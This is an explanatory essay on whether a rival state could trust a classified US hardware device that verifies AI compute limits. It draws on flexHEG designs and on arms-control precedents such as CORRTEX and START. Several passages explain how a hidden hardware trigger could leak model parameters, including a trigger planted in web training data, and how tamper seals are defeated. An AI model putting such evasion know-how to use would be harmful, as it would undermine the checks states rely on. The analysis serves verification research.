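# Convincing a rival state to trust classified AI verification designs

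## Why a secret design is hard for a rival to accept

States that agree to limit the development of artificial intelligence (AI) need a way to check that the other side is complying. Some proposals build this check into the hardware. Companies and governments train and run advanced AI systems on large numbers of specialised chips, called accelerators, in data centres. A function in or beside each chip, called a verification feature, could report how the owner uses the chip or prevent uses that the agreement forbids.

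Suppose that the United States develops a verification device, classifies the design, and asks China to run it in Chinese data centres. American officials say that the device counts computing operations, sends out one figure a month and does nothing else. Chinese engineers can handle the device, switch it on and watch its messages, but they cannot see the circuit diagrams or the source code, and nobody will explain the designers' choices to them. Suppose also that the United States installs the same device in its own data centres and offers Beijing the monthly figures. China then has to decide whether to install the device and whether to believe the American figures, and the classification makes both decisions harder.

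Here, the United States is the designer state, which develops the device and decides what to keep secret. The inspected party (arms-control texts often call it the host) is the state whose data centres are checked, and the inspecting party is the state that relies on the reports. China is the inspected party when the device is in Chinese data centres and the inspecting party when it is in American ones.

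### What a verification feature would do

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) describes a detailed public design called flexHEG. Two of its four authors worked at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder of research. A tamper-proof enclosure holds the accelerator, its memory and a second, smaller processor. All traffic between the accelerator and the outside world goes through the smaller processor, which can read it, block it or encrypt it. That processor could be programmed to cap the number of arithmetic operations in a training run or the size of the dataset, refuse large computations to anyone without a current licence, or require a standard set of safety tests during training. A 2025 essay published by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, adds that the hardware could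 establish where a chip is and apply different rules in different places.

Some of these functions only report, while others give the device power over the chip. If somebody breaks into the flexHEG enclosure, sensors trigger a wipe of the secret keys and the device destroys the accelerator, for example by blowing a large number of microscopic fuses. The designers also consider having the smaller processor require a software update about every three months and block the chip if none arrives. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) notes that verification alone does not need this power, because an enclosure that shows signs of tampering is enough to check what an owner has done. The power to disable a chip becomes necessary only when the agreement concerns what the owner will do later, because the owner could otherwise remove the device and carry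 on. An inspected party therefore has much less to fear from a device that can only report.

A 2026 IFP report on automated AI research describes a simpler kind of device, a meter that records a data centre's power draw from outside the chips. Such meters could be useful because training a model and running a finished one leave different traces in the electricity use. IFP acknowledges that it is an open question whether they still work when the operator disguises one activity as the other.

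Ordinary security chips already hold secret keys and resist tampering. Many processors refuse to run low-level software that the manufacturer has not signed, and a technique called confidential computing lets a chip prove to a distant customer which code it is running. Petrie and colleagues describe flexHEG as an extension of confidential computing. But an ordinary security chip mostly protects the owner, or the owner's customers, against outsiders, while a verification feature has to protect an outsider against the owner, who has constant access to the device in his own building and can get help from a national laboratory.

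### Certification and authentication

Arms controllers faced this problem decades before it came up for AI chips. An inspector who wants to confirm that a container holds a nuclear warhead can measure its radiation, but the full spectrum would reveal secrets of the warhead's design. The usual answer is an information barrier, which consists of equipment and procedures that take the sensitive measurement and release only an agreed result, such as yes or no. *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers* (Tolk, 2007), a talk from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, says the barrier must keep the host's classified information from the inspecting party and promote assurance that the result is accurate.

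Certification is how the inspected party satisfies itself that the device is safe and leaks no secrets. Authentication is how the inspecting party satisfies itself that the device works as specified and that its results are genuine. People outside this field use both terms more loosely.

Certification covers more than reading a device's messages. Tolk gives the example of how long a detector takes to reach its answer. A strong radioactive source yields enough counts quickly, so an attentive inspector can learn something about the warhead from a short measurement, even if the display shows only a green light. An AI device could leak information in the same way if its "within the limit" report arrived a little sooner or later depending on the workload. The timing would then be a hidden channel, a way for the device to send information that the inspected party cannot see in its messages.

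If the American device follows the flexHEG layout, it sits on each accelerator's only connection to the outside world and can read what goes in and out, which may include the parameters of a commercially valuable model or the data of a military one. It may also be able to switch the accelerator off. The Chinese engineers who have to certify the device need to know that it will do these things only under the agreed rules. If the design is classified, they have only the designer state's assurances and whatever they can learn by examining the device from the outside. Accidents are also a concern, because a fault that locked up accelerators in every participating data centre at once would do much the same damage as deliberate sabotage.

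China's position is different, and in one way worse, when it relies on reports from American data centres, because the United States has then designed the device, built it, and kept it on its own premises. Tolk warns of the "hidden switch", a feature that lets an adversary make equipment behave correctly under test and give altered results in use, and he states that performance testing will not detect one. For example, a counter that stops counting when it meets a particular pattern of data would appear to work correctly in every trial that China ran without knowing the pattern.

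Petrie and Aarne list these dangers separately in their design requirements. The device must have no backdoors for secret surveillance or control, which the inspected party fears, and no deliberate flaws that would let insiders bypass the guarantees, which the inspecting party fears. Third parties must also be able to verify that the whole system is operating as expected, because otherwise there would be only promises that the other requirements had been met.

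*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, notes that some agreements require states to demonstrate their own compliance while checking their peers'. If both sides use the classified American device under such a reciprocal agreement, China bears much more of the burden, because it has to certify the device at home and authenticate it abroad without having the design. The United States knows what it built, so it only needs to confirm that the units in China are still the ones it sent and that nobody has tampered with them. Secrecy may even help it do that.

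### Why a government would classify

No government appears to have published its reasons for classifying an AI verification device, but one can build a reasonable case for classification from related work.

The first reason for secrecy is anti-tamper protection. An inspected state that wants to cheat holds the device, can study it for as long as it likes, and can call on its best engineers. Every detail it learns about where the sensors are and what triggers them helps it defeat the device sooner. Physical protection is also too weak for these details to be disclosed safely. *Protecting Nuclear Safeguards Monitoring Data from Tampering* (Johnston, Timmons and Warner, 2007) reports that a specialist team at Los Alamos studied hundreds of tamper-indicating seals over fifteen years, including seals used for nuclear safeguards, and defeated every one quickly with low-tech tools.

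The designer state also has reason to keep its device's weaknesses secret. Any serious programme will hire people to attack its own device. IFP, for instance, wants US intelligence agencies to attack its proposed verifiable data centre, since amateurs and academics will not match a state's capabilities. The attackers' report would show a rival how to cheat until engineers had repaired the faults, and faults in silicon are slow to repair. Sharing the design could also endanger the designer state's own data centres. IFP observes that some verification mechanisms may give hostile states and insiders more ways to attack, and a rival with the full design would know how a component attached to a great many American accelerators works.

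Intelligence techniques are harder for outsiders to see but probably matter a great deal to the officials who decide. IFP recommends that intelligence agencies track foreign computing power through intercepted communications, human sources, satellite imagery and supply-chain data, partly because no device can report on a data centre that nobody has declared. A designer who knows what the agencies can already see will build the device to cover what they cannot. The reasons for each design choice would then reveal the limits of American intelligence, even if the circuit diagram did not.

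Finally, the methods that keep an inspected state out of a verification device resemble those that keep an enemy out of a captured missile's electronics. If the designer state borrowed from its weapons programmes, publishing the design would expose the weapons. It could avoid this by using only components with no military history, but that would take longer and might weaken the protection.

Some of these reasons for secrecy do not apply to the design itself. A list of unrepaired faults and a file of intelligence assessments are separate documents from the source code, and a government can keep them secret while publishing the code. The anti-tamper and military arguments do apply to the design. Harack and colleagues describe a general transparency-security tradeoff, in which the openness a state needs to demonstrate compliance is believed to make it less secure. They have in mind the state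 under inspection, which does not want to expose its AI work. Classifying the device creates the same tradeoff for the designer state, which now has secrets to protect from the people it is trying to reassure.

### What inspected states ask for

Johnston and colleagues, who had long experience of finding vulnerabilities in monitoring equipment, stress that treaty monitoring is unusual because the adversary is a sovereign state that owns the monitored building. A bank does not explain its alarm to burglars, but an inspected state will "often insist on a full, detailed understanding" of the monitoring strategies, hardware and security techniques. The reasons they list are safety, security, counterintelligence, reciprocity, nationalism and geopolitics. They expect that inspectors will probably have to disclose the algorithm that protects the data, and that the state may also demand the source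 code.

This claim rests on practitioners' judgement, not a count of treaties, and "often" allows for exceptions. It also concerns equipment that a state loses far less by refusing than it would by refusing a whole generation of AI chips. Still, the reasons apply fairly well to AI. Counterintelligence and reciprocity are, if anything, stronger motives when the device sits beside a state's most valuable computers.

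The article then assumes the method has been disclosed and examines what protection remains. The inspected state knows the true readings because they describe its own facility, and it can probably obtain the encrypted record. With an ordinary cipher, knowing the readings, the encrypted record and the method would give the state a much better chance of working out the key and then forging new records.

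The proposed remedy encrypts each digit with a fresh random substitution table and erases the table immediately after use. In the worked example, the reading 1663 becomes 2807. The first table turns 1 into 2, the second 6 into 8, the third 6 into 0 and the fourth 3 into 7. An inspected state that knows both numbers learns one entry from each table but not the other nine. To make the record show a 5 instead of the 1, it has to guess which of the nine remaining digits stood for 5 in the first table, and it has a 1 in 9 chance of being right. To change all four digits, it has to guess correctly four times, a chance of 1 in 9 × 9 × 9 × 9, or 1 in 6,561, and a real record is much longer.

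That protects past readings, but the tables for future readings are still inside the device, and an intruder could take them. Johnston and colleagues therefore keep a pool of, say, a hundred tables and let a random-number formula pick the next one. The formula can be public, and only its starting value is secret. If the device detects a break-in, it has to erase just two bytes to keep the intruder from learning the order of the tables, whereas they say high-security ciphers require keys of at least 256 bytes. This part does depend on the device detecting the intrusion, which is the weak point of all such equipment.

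A monitoring system can keep a small secret, a number that changes and can be destroyed, while its owner discloses the whole method. This weakens the argument that anti-tamper protection requires a classified design, but does not refute it, because the layout of the sensors that detect intrusion may be worth hiding. The scheme also addresses only an inspecting party's worry that the host will falsify the data, not a state's suspicion of the designer. Tolk's principles are relevant to that suspicion. They require that source code for all software be open to inspection, and that designers document every feature thoroughly and plan for authentication from the first concept. Tolk presents these as basic principles, not as extras for when relations are friendly.

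### Open and government-led proposals

Petrie and colleagues want the whole flexHEG design to be open source, so that outside auditors can confirm that it does only what it should and cannot serve as a backdoor for spying or interference. The device would send out no data without the owner's permission and review. Owners could compile its software themselves from the published code, and Petrie and colleagues think it should be feasible to run the chips with no outside connection at all. In 2024 they were still uncertain how secure and verifiable engineers could make the design. The prototype then being built, from off-the-shelf parts at under $5,000 a unit, was not meant to meet all their security requirements. The open design is still a proposal, and no rival state has accepted it.

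In 2025, IFP likewise called for an open, publicly backed research programme lasting three years and costing about $30 million. It argued that secrecy had repeatedly proved a poor way to build secure systems in cybersecurity. Openness also lets a wider community test the device and come to trust it. The programme would develop the technology up to a prototype that works in a realistic setting, then hand it to industry.

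By 2026 IFP was proposing a more central role for the government. Its report proposes an AI Verification Consortium, led jointly by industry and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body. The consortium would fund technical teams, provide hardware for experiments, run prize competitions and coordinate the construction of a fully verifiable data centre. Barely 50 people worldwide now work in the field, by what IFP calls an optimistic measure. IFP concedes in a note that American government involvement might lower foreign governments' confidence in the result, and that ideally those governments would take part in the research or at least be able to see into it. But it says the work is urgent enough that speed probably matters more than international buy-in. The hurry is understandable, but these priorities seem wrong for a device whose purpose is to convince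 foreigners.

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) makes the proposal closest to a military programme in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*. She considers a future in which the US government takes direct control of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds humans in all cognitive areas. As one safeguard, she recommends a separate verification project in a national laboratory, possibly Sandia, and a defence contract with Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, to speed up work on the hardware. The government could use the Defense Production Act to make Nvidia prioritise the contract.

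Defence ministries fund plenty of unclassified research, and the decision to classify particular information is separate from the decision to award a contract. Hastings-Woodhouse argues that verification technology lacks the strategic sensitivity of powerful AI models, so the team could work under lighter security clearances and might collaborate with similar projects abroad. She cites the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists worked together to develop and test seismic methods for monitoring nuclear tests.

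A contract with Nvidia would raise a more ordinary obstacle, because a company's trade secrets can shut out Chinese auditors as effectively as government classification. Petrie and Aarne warn that building verification into the accelerator itself requires the manufacturer's help and is complicated by its proprietary designs, and that deep integration makes outside audits difficult. They suggest putting the verification functions in dedicated blocks of the chip and publishing the designs of those blocks. They also discuss devices that engineers could add to existing accelerators. These devices belong with the wider class of hardware that both parties can trust.

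The designer state has to decide early whether to classify the design. Petrie and Aarne estimate that it might take one to four years to add the verification feature to all leading chip designs, and then another 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to drop out of frontier work, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. A government that classifies the design at the start may not find out until the end of that period that its rival will not accept it.

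No classified programme to build AI verification devices is publicly known. This is only weak evidence that none exists, because a government can classify a programme's existence as well as its contents, and the agencies most likely to run one do not usually announce such work.

### The United States and China in 2026

Chinese regulators have already voiced suspicion of American chips, even without a classified verification feature. In July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips contain backdoors. The episode is poor evidence of whether the H20 has one, and China had commercial reasons to discourage purchases from an American supplier. But it suggests how China might receive a device that actually reports to a foreign government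 and has a secret design.

American legislation may feed the same suspicion. The Chip Security Act, a bill that IFP was still urging the US Congress to pass in its 2026 report, would require AI chips to have a way to verify their location, in order to prevent smuggling. IFP describes the location check as privacy-preserving, but the check's purpose is to enforce American export controls, which China never agreed to. A Chinese official might understandably see little difference between this check and a very similar feature that serves a treaty.

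The US and China have nonetheless begun to talk about AI. On 24 September 2026, China's commerce ministry announced that the two governments had held a first dialogue on AI within their trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). After a later summit in Washington, the White House said that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* quotes a similar account from China's foreign ministry, which described talks on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents.

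The stated aims are modest. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent named preventing misunderstandings, exchanging good practice in testing advanced models, preserving human judgement and having a direct line for serious incidents. Verification hardware is not among them. IFP would like to add it, and suggests that the two sides start by discussing which technologies they would use and whether they would audit each other directly or through a third party. The specialists quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expect only a mechanism for the two sides to notify each other of incidents, without technological cooperation or comprehensive governance. One of them, Paul Triolo, thinks even that channel will last only if the two sides can protect the sensitive information that passes through it.

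## What testing and dismantling can show

Even without design documents, the Chinese engineers can test the American device, and if they have several units they can take some apart. Testing can show that the device does its stated job, and taking units apart can show that they are all alike. It is much harder to find out by either method whether the device can also do something its designers have not mentioned.

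### Running a sealed device

In functional testing, engineers give a device known inputs and check the outputs, without needing to know what is inside. The Chinese engineers could run a training job whose size they know exactly and see whether the device reports the right number of operations. They could repeat this with large and small jobs, in hot and cold rooms, and with power cuts halfway through. They could also record every message and measure the device's radio emissions and electricity use. After a few months they would know how accurate the device is, how often it breaks down and whether it slows the accelerators. They would also have caught any crude misbehaviour, such as an unexplained message every night.

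Testing is well worth doing because many faults are accidents, which tend to show up in ordinary use. Brotz's Sandia paper, *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems*, sums up certification and authentication as making sure that equipment has the agreed functions and no additional ones. Tests can confirm the agreed functions fairly well. But engineers would have to try every possible input to rule out additional functions by testing alone, because a deliberately hidden function, such as Tolk's "hidden switch", may respond to only one input.

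A small circuit could compare each incoming 64-bit number with a secret one and, when they match, start leaking the parameters of the owner's model. There are 2^64 such numbers, or about 1.8 × 10^19. A tester who tries a billion a second would cover 0.17% of them in a year and need about 585 years to try them all. A government could test a thousand devices in parallel and finish in about seven months, so a 64-bit secret is not quite safe from a determined rival. But the designer can use a 128-bit number instead. There are about 3.4 × 10^38 of those, and testing one device at the same rate for a year would cover roughly one part in 10^22 of them. Even a million devices in parallel would make no practical difference, and the longer comparison needs very little extra circuitry.

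The calculation also overstates the tester's chances, because it assumes the tester would notice when the right number came up. A function that responds by sending its ordinary report a few microseconds late might go unnoticed. The trigger could also be a date or a sequence of events spread over a week, rather than a single number.

The designer state needs some way to deliver the trigger. If the device is in a Chinese data centre, the trigger could arrive in a software update or a renewed licence. Because the device reads the traffic to the accelerator, the trigger could also arrive in text on a public website that a Chinese company later collects as training data. If the device is in an American data centre, delivery is no problem, because the Americans supply every input.

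Testing abroad is also hard to keep secret from the host. *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012), a Los Alamos paper, describes this difficulty for nuclear inspections. The traditional way to check a radiation instrument is to have it measure a source without giving the instrument or its designer information about that source in advance. In a warhead inspection, the source would be several kilograms of weapons material in a building the host controls, and it is difficult to see how an inspector could place it in the machine without the host knowing which source it was. MacArthur and colleagues suggest a generator that imitates the detectors' signals, but that would leave the detectors untested. Chinese inspectors in an American data centre would face much the same problem, because their test job would have to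 arrive over American networks and a rigged device would only need to operate as declared during the test.

### Taking some of the units apart

Opening a unit shows only what is inside that one and may well destroy it, so the inspected party can test a sample instead. The designer state supplies a batch of units that it says are identical, and the inspected party dismantles some at random and installs the rest. The designer state does not know in advance which units will be opened, so it cannot arrange for the examiners to see only units built as declared.

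Suppose that the batch contains N units, of which m are altered, and the inspected party dismantles k. The chance that it finds at least one altered unit is

1 − C(N − m, k) / C(N, k)

where C(N, k) is the number of different ways to choose k units out of N. The fraction is the chance that the examiners draw only unaltered units. With 100 units, 5 of them altered, and 20 dismantled, it is the chance that all 5 altered units end up among the 80 that nobody opens:

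(80 × 79 × 78 × 77 × 76) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) ≈ 0.32

The examiners therefore have about a 68% chance of finding at least one altered unit. If they dismantle 45 units, the chance rises to about 95%.

These figures assume that the examiners recognise every altered unit they take apart. If they recognise only half of them, the 68% falls to about 41%. The chance of detection also falls when fewer units are altered. If only one of the hundred is altered, dismantling 20 finds it 20% of the time.

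In a large batch, examiners can detect widespread tampering by opening a small share of the units. If 5% of 10,000 units are altered, a random sample of about 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. But if only 5 of the 10,000 are altered, the examiners have to open about 4,500 for the same chance. How much this matters depends on what the alteration does. A state that wanted to falsify the total for a whole country would have to alter a great many units. A spy might need only one, but it would have to end up beside the right accelerator, which the inspected party can make unlikely by assigning units to machines at random.

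The main limit of sampling is that it detects only differences. It can show that the units match each other or a reference the designer state has disclosed, but not that the reference is harmless. If the designers put the same hidden function in every unit, the samples will still match each other. This is also the easiest way for a state that controls the design to cheat, because it needs only one version of the device and the factory doesn't have to keep altered units separate.

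Dismantling can also reveal the designer state's secrets. A well-equipped laboratory can remove a chip's layers one at a time, photograph each and reconstruct much of the circuit. A government that lets its rival dismantle units has to assume that the rival will learn much of the hardware design, even though it is classified. The government can forbid dismantling, but it can hardly enforce the ban on thousands of devices in another country's buildings. In practice, classification would mostly protect what the rival can't learn by opening the hardware, such as software that the device erases when somebody breaks in, the list of known faults and the reasons for the designers' choices.

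### CORRTEX and the Joint Verification Experiment

The United States and the Soviet Union had to solve a similar problem in the late 1980s, when the Americans wanted to bring a measuring system called CORRTEX to Soviet nuclear test sites. The *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1974), usually called the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, prohibits underground weapon tests above 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. At first each side judged the other's tests using seismic stations outside the testing country.

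van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, give a critical account of how the Americans did this. They measured the seismic magnitude of an explosion and converted it to a yield with a formula of the form

magnitude = A + B log(yield) + correction

The correction was necessary because the hot rock under Nevada absorbs seismic waves, which makes an explosion there look smaller than the same explosion in Kazakhstan. Without a correction, the Nevada formula gave 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton test in Alaska. In 1977 a scientific panel advising the Air Force accepted that Soviet tests needed a correction, but recommended only about half the correction the data suggested because it preferred not to underestimate the tests. Van der Vink and Paine argue that this was largely why American administrations repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations between 1981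 and 1990.

The United States classified its values of A and B, so Soviet scientists could reject the accusation but not check the calculation behind it. An inspected state has reason to fear a wrong answer as well as a leak, and a wrong answer is hard to contest when the method is secret.

President Reagan wanted to measure yield at the test site instead, using a method called CORRTEX (Continuous Reflectometry for Radius versus Time Experiments). A crew lowers an electrical cable into a second hole, drilled about ten metres from the one that holds the bomb. When the bomb explodes, the shock wave moves out through the rock and crushes the cable, steadily shortening it over a few milliseconds. Recorders at the surface track the cable's length electrically. Analysts use these measurements to work out how far the shock wave had travelled at each moment, then estimate the yield by fitting a formula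 based on earlier American tests.

The result depends on knowing a good deal about the site. For a test near 150 kilotons, an error of one metre in the distance from the bomb to the cable changes the estimate by about 50 kilotons. The result also depends on which milliseconds of data are used. For one American test of 62 kilotons, a 4.5-millisecond stretch gave an average of 110 kilotons, while a better-chosen stretch of 3.7 milliseconds gave 60. The administration predicted that CORRTEX would be accurate to within a factor of 1.3 at Soviet sites. A study for the US Congress concluded that properly calibrated seismic stations would be about as accurate.

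In December 1987 the two governments agreed to try out their methods together. Each could measure one or two explosions of 100 to 150 kilotons at the other's test site, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests*. The first explosion of this Joint Verification Experiment took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988 (Reagan Library, 1988). It cost $25 million, and its only purpose was to demonstrate the monitors, an official said in the Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat*. The Americans flew heavy equipment to Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan, for the second explosion. A photograph in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *JVE at Nevada Test Site* shows an Air Force crew securing 130,000 pounds (59 tonnes) of CORRTEX gear for the flight.

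The Americans gave the Soviets information about their equipment rather than asking them to accept it as a sealed box. Delegations visited each other's test sites before the experiment, and an American official quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Open Nuclear Test Facility to U.S. Scientists* said, "We want to show them that CORRTEX does everything we say it does." A file list at the US National Archives includes documents and presentations that the Soviets received, among them papers on the accuracy of the timing signals, getting to know the seismic equipment, "intrusiveness issues" and the preliminary evaluation of an "anti-intrusion device". The titles show that the two sides discussed what else the equipment might pick up, but not how much technical detail each paper contained.

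In Nevada, CORRTEX measured a yield of about 155 to 163 kilotons, above the treaty limit. The Soviet news agency TASS pointed out that the seismic method the Americans had dismissed gave 140 kilotons, the planned yield. The error was within the predicted factor of 1.3, so the result did not discredit CORRTEX, but it did little to support the claim that it was better than seismology.

After the second explosion, the American government declared on 14 September 1988 that the experiments had demonstrated the "effectiveness and nonintrusiveness" of CORRTEX and should allow the Soviet Union to accept its routine use (Reagan Library, 1988). The Soviets did accept it, but the demonstration was not the only reason. Van der Vink and Paine cite a Soviet foreign ministry official who said that his government did not want to offend Washington while it was seeking agreements on strategic and conventional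 forces. They also speculate that Soviet weapons scientists, like some American officials, welcomed CORRTEX as a distraction from a complete test ban.

### The rights in the 1990 protocol

The treaty came into force on 11 December 1990, with a new protocol that regulated the equipment in great detail. The protocol calls the state that explodes the weapon the "testing party" (the inspected party in the terms used above) and the state that measures the explosion the "verifying party". Either country could have either role.

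Well before any test, the inspected party could inspect the equipment "and every component thereof". The inspecting party had to send a complete inventory at least seven days before delivery, along with operating instructions, technical specifications, and electrical and block diagrams of the system and its components. The inspected party then had up to 45 days from receipt to approve the equipment or to state in writing which features were unacceptable on grounds of intrusiveness, containment of the explosion, safety or security. It had to return everything in the same condition within 50 days of delivery. The inspecting party could modify rejected equipment and resubmit it.

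For each CORRTEX measurement, the inspecting party normally delivered two identical sets of the main equipment in sealed containers. The inspected party chose one set for use and put its own seals on it, then kept the other for up to 30 days to examine in private. The inspected party also mixed the two sets of cables while the inspecting party watched, randomly sorted them into two new sets, and chose one for use. It could cut up to 150 metres of cable from the set it examined and run non-destructive tests on the cables chosen for use to check that they were of the same construction.

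This is random selection with a batch of two. If one set was altered, the inspected party would have only a one-half chance of picking it for examination. But the party could inspect the used equipment in private for 30 days after the explosion, so it would eventually have access to both sets. It could also erase the computers' memories before returning them, because the protocol does not count deleting stored information as damage.

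Another set of rules was meant to stop the equipment from collecting data it did not need. A cable ten metres from a nuclear explosion also picks up an electromagnetic pulse, which could carry information about the weapon. The protocol therefore required an "anti-intrusiveness device" in every cable between the measurement hole and the recording station, to interrupt any signal unrelated to the yield. The inspected party supplied this device from among models that both sides had approved, and the inspecting party's staff installed it under observation. Both sides could test it until the final rehearsal, but neither could handle it without the other present. After everyone had left the area before the explosion, the inspected party had sole control over triggering the device.

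The inspected party also received a description of the recording format and the computer program so that it could read any digital recordings. Before the final rehearsal and again before the explosion, two of its people could enter each recording station, confirm that the equipment was in the agreed configuration and leave with the inspectors. Afterwards the inspectors made two identical copies of the recordings, and the inspected party chose which one to keep. The inspectors kept the second copy and no other data of this kind.

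In the best-documented case of a state accepting a rival's measuring equipment, the inspecting party disclosed every component, with diagrams. The protocol does not mention source code, and a description of a program reveals much less than the program itself, but nothing in the text allowed the inspecting party to keep any of the hardware secret. Even with this disclosure, the two sides wanted a host-controlled switch in the cable.

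The Soviet Union accepted these rules and took part in the 1988 experiment, but it never had to let CORRTEX measure one of its own weapon tests under the protocol. The last Soviet nuclear test took place on 24 October 1990, seven weeks before the treaty came into force, and the new verification rights covered only tests at least 200 days after that.

### Radiation detectors under START and New START

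The treaties that limited American and Russian strategic weapons used much simpler equipment. Inspectors under START I, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991, could bring neutron detectors to check whether an object was emitting radiation. A neutron count reveals far less about a warhead than its full radiation spectrum does, so the host had less to protect.

The host could still examine the instrument. Under the State Department's *Procedures for the Use of Radiation Detection Equipment*, an annex to START I, the inspecting party had to deliver one of each item of its detection equipment to the inspected party before first using such equipment in an inspection. The inspected party could examine the item or buy it. The rule covered every model and excluded only the calibration source, a small piece of radioactive material used to check the detector. The right to buy is better than the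 30 days the test-ban protocol allowed, since the buyer need not return the item and can presumably take it apart.

The rules for using the detectors also required some functional testing. A text from the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, the body in which the two states worked out the details of START I, required confirmation that each neutron detector was working. The inspecting party then took two background readings with the calibration source at least three metres away, and compared their difference with 30% of their average. Under a commission agreement, the host's own escort took the radiation measurements in some inspections.

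New START, the 2010 treaty, used a form of joint custody for inspection equipment generally. Its *Annex on Inspection Activities* allowed the inspected party to provide storage containers at the points of entry, secured with the inspecting party's locks and seals. Representatives of both states had to be present whenever anyone needed access to the equipment. This protected the inspectors' detectors while they were stored in the host's country and let the host observe whenever the containers were opened.

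Good rules about equipment don't help when a state refuses to let inspectors in. Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023. The dispute concerned the inspections themselves, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START Fact Sheet* (2024) quotes the State Department's complaint that Russia was refusing to facilitate inspection activities.

### Who handles the device last

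Joint storage deals with a problem common to all these arrangements. Whichever side last has the device to itself can change it after the other has finished examining it. The inspecting party could add a way to send out the host's secrets, and the host could make the device report compliance whatever it measures. Each side therefore wants to be the last to inspect the device in private, but only one can be.

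Brotz applies the same reasoning to commercial equipment. The last party to have sole control of an instrument counts as its supplier, so if a host buys an instrument in a shop before the inspectors arrive, the inspectors have to treat it as the host's own equipment. The same would apply to verification devices that an American data centre receives from a neutral factory, since the Americans would have sole control of them from delivery until the Chinese inspectors arrived.

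In the usual way of developing equipment, MacArthur and colleagues point out, one party designs and builds the system to its own satisfaction and the other then tries to gain confidence in it. The International Atomic Energy Agency mostly does this as the inspecting party, and the host gets a chance to certify the result. In some American work on warhead measurement the host built the system and the inspectors' chance to authenticate it was often very constrained. MacArthur and colleagues propose that the two sides carry out certification and authentication together, in six steps:

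1. Both parties develop the system jointly, and each keeps an identical reference copy.
2. The host certifies several copies in private.
3. The inspecting party randomly chooses one copy for the inspection and at least one more to take home. The rest go into storage under joint seal as spares.
4. The inspecting party examines the copy at home in any way it likes.
5. Both parties test the chosen copy together at the host's facility.
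6. They use it for the inspection.

The host has the last private access to every copy, so it can be confident that none will leak. But it certifies them without knowing which copy the inspectors will take away, so it risks getting caught if it has altered some. The test-ban protocol protected the inspecting party in the same way. That party had the last private access to both sets of equipment, and the host chose one set for use and examined the other.

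The procedure depends on custody. The host has to guard the copies from certification until the inspection, and the inspectors have to make sure that nobody swaps or alters the chosen copies. The seals that would normally help are weak, as the Los Alamos break-in tests showed. MacArthur and colleagues concede that the practical side of random selection is not well understood and that it becomes cumbersome and expensive when carried to extremes. They report only a partial demonstration of joint development, and the complete procedure was still a proposal in 2012.

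It also assumes an open design. Its principles include transparency, components that both sides can fully inspect, and documentation complete enough for an independent party to build a copy. Neither side may include a "black box", defined as any element that the other does not fully understand. The system also has to be unclassified when it is switched off, because otherwise the host could not let a copy leave the country. A classified American device breaks these rules because the Chinese have no part in the design and the Americans would not want them to take a copy home.

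MacArthur and colleagues expect both states to compromise because either can veto the system, and because most such treaties are reciprocal, so the states take turns as host and inspector. China could also veto an AI device, but reciprocity would help it less if every device came from the United States.

### Comparing chips with a design

If the United States does disclose the design, or at least the part that goes into the chip, China can check more than whether the chips are all alike. Inspectors could take accelerators at random from a factory's output or from working data centres, image their circuits and compare them with the design that both governments have studied.

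Two reports on AI verification depend on a check of this kind. One is *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) that appeared online in 2025. Scher and Thiergart consider chips that prove their own location, which works only if the factory has built the correct mechanism into each chip and made it hard to tamper with. They also suggest monitoring fabrication plants to track where chips are from the start. Inspectors at a plant would be well placed to take samples.

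Engineers write a chip's design as code in a hardware description language, much as programmers write software. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper led by the RAND Corporation, lists checking whether that code matches a scan of the finished chip's layout as an open research challenge. Baker and colleagues think that functions built into AI chips could eventually leave the smallest margin of error of any verification method, but that these functions now face unsolved technical problems and severe security challenges, including suppliers that the parties do not trust.

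A chip is hard to compare with its own design because the two have different forms. Brotz distinguishes exact comparisons from functional ones. An exact comparison checks something against a trusted copy, such as a program in a device against a reference file. A single different bit counts as a failure, so a match leaves very little doubt. In a functional comparison, the two things have different forms, and the examiner has to work out whether they do the same job and nothing more. The design code describes what a chip should do, software turns it into a list of connected components, and more software arranges those components on the silicon. Each of these steps needs a functional comparison, and Brotz expects some doubt to remain even when everything appears to match. In many cases, the tools for these comparisons are still being researched or do not exist.

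He suggests a sensible way to test a tool. One team takes a trusted design, adds or removes functions, and produces the altered layouts. The tool must then identify which layouts still match the original. Running it on unaltered designs also shows how often it raises a false alarm. Brotz proposes that one organisation build the equipment and another test it blind, and he offers this as a model for international collaboration. Chinese and American laboratories could run such a test on a harmless practice chip, long before either government had anything secret to disclose. The results would also provide the recognition rate assumed in the sampling formula.

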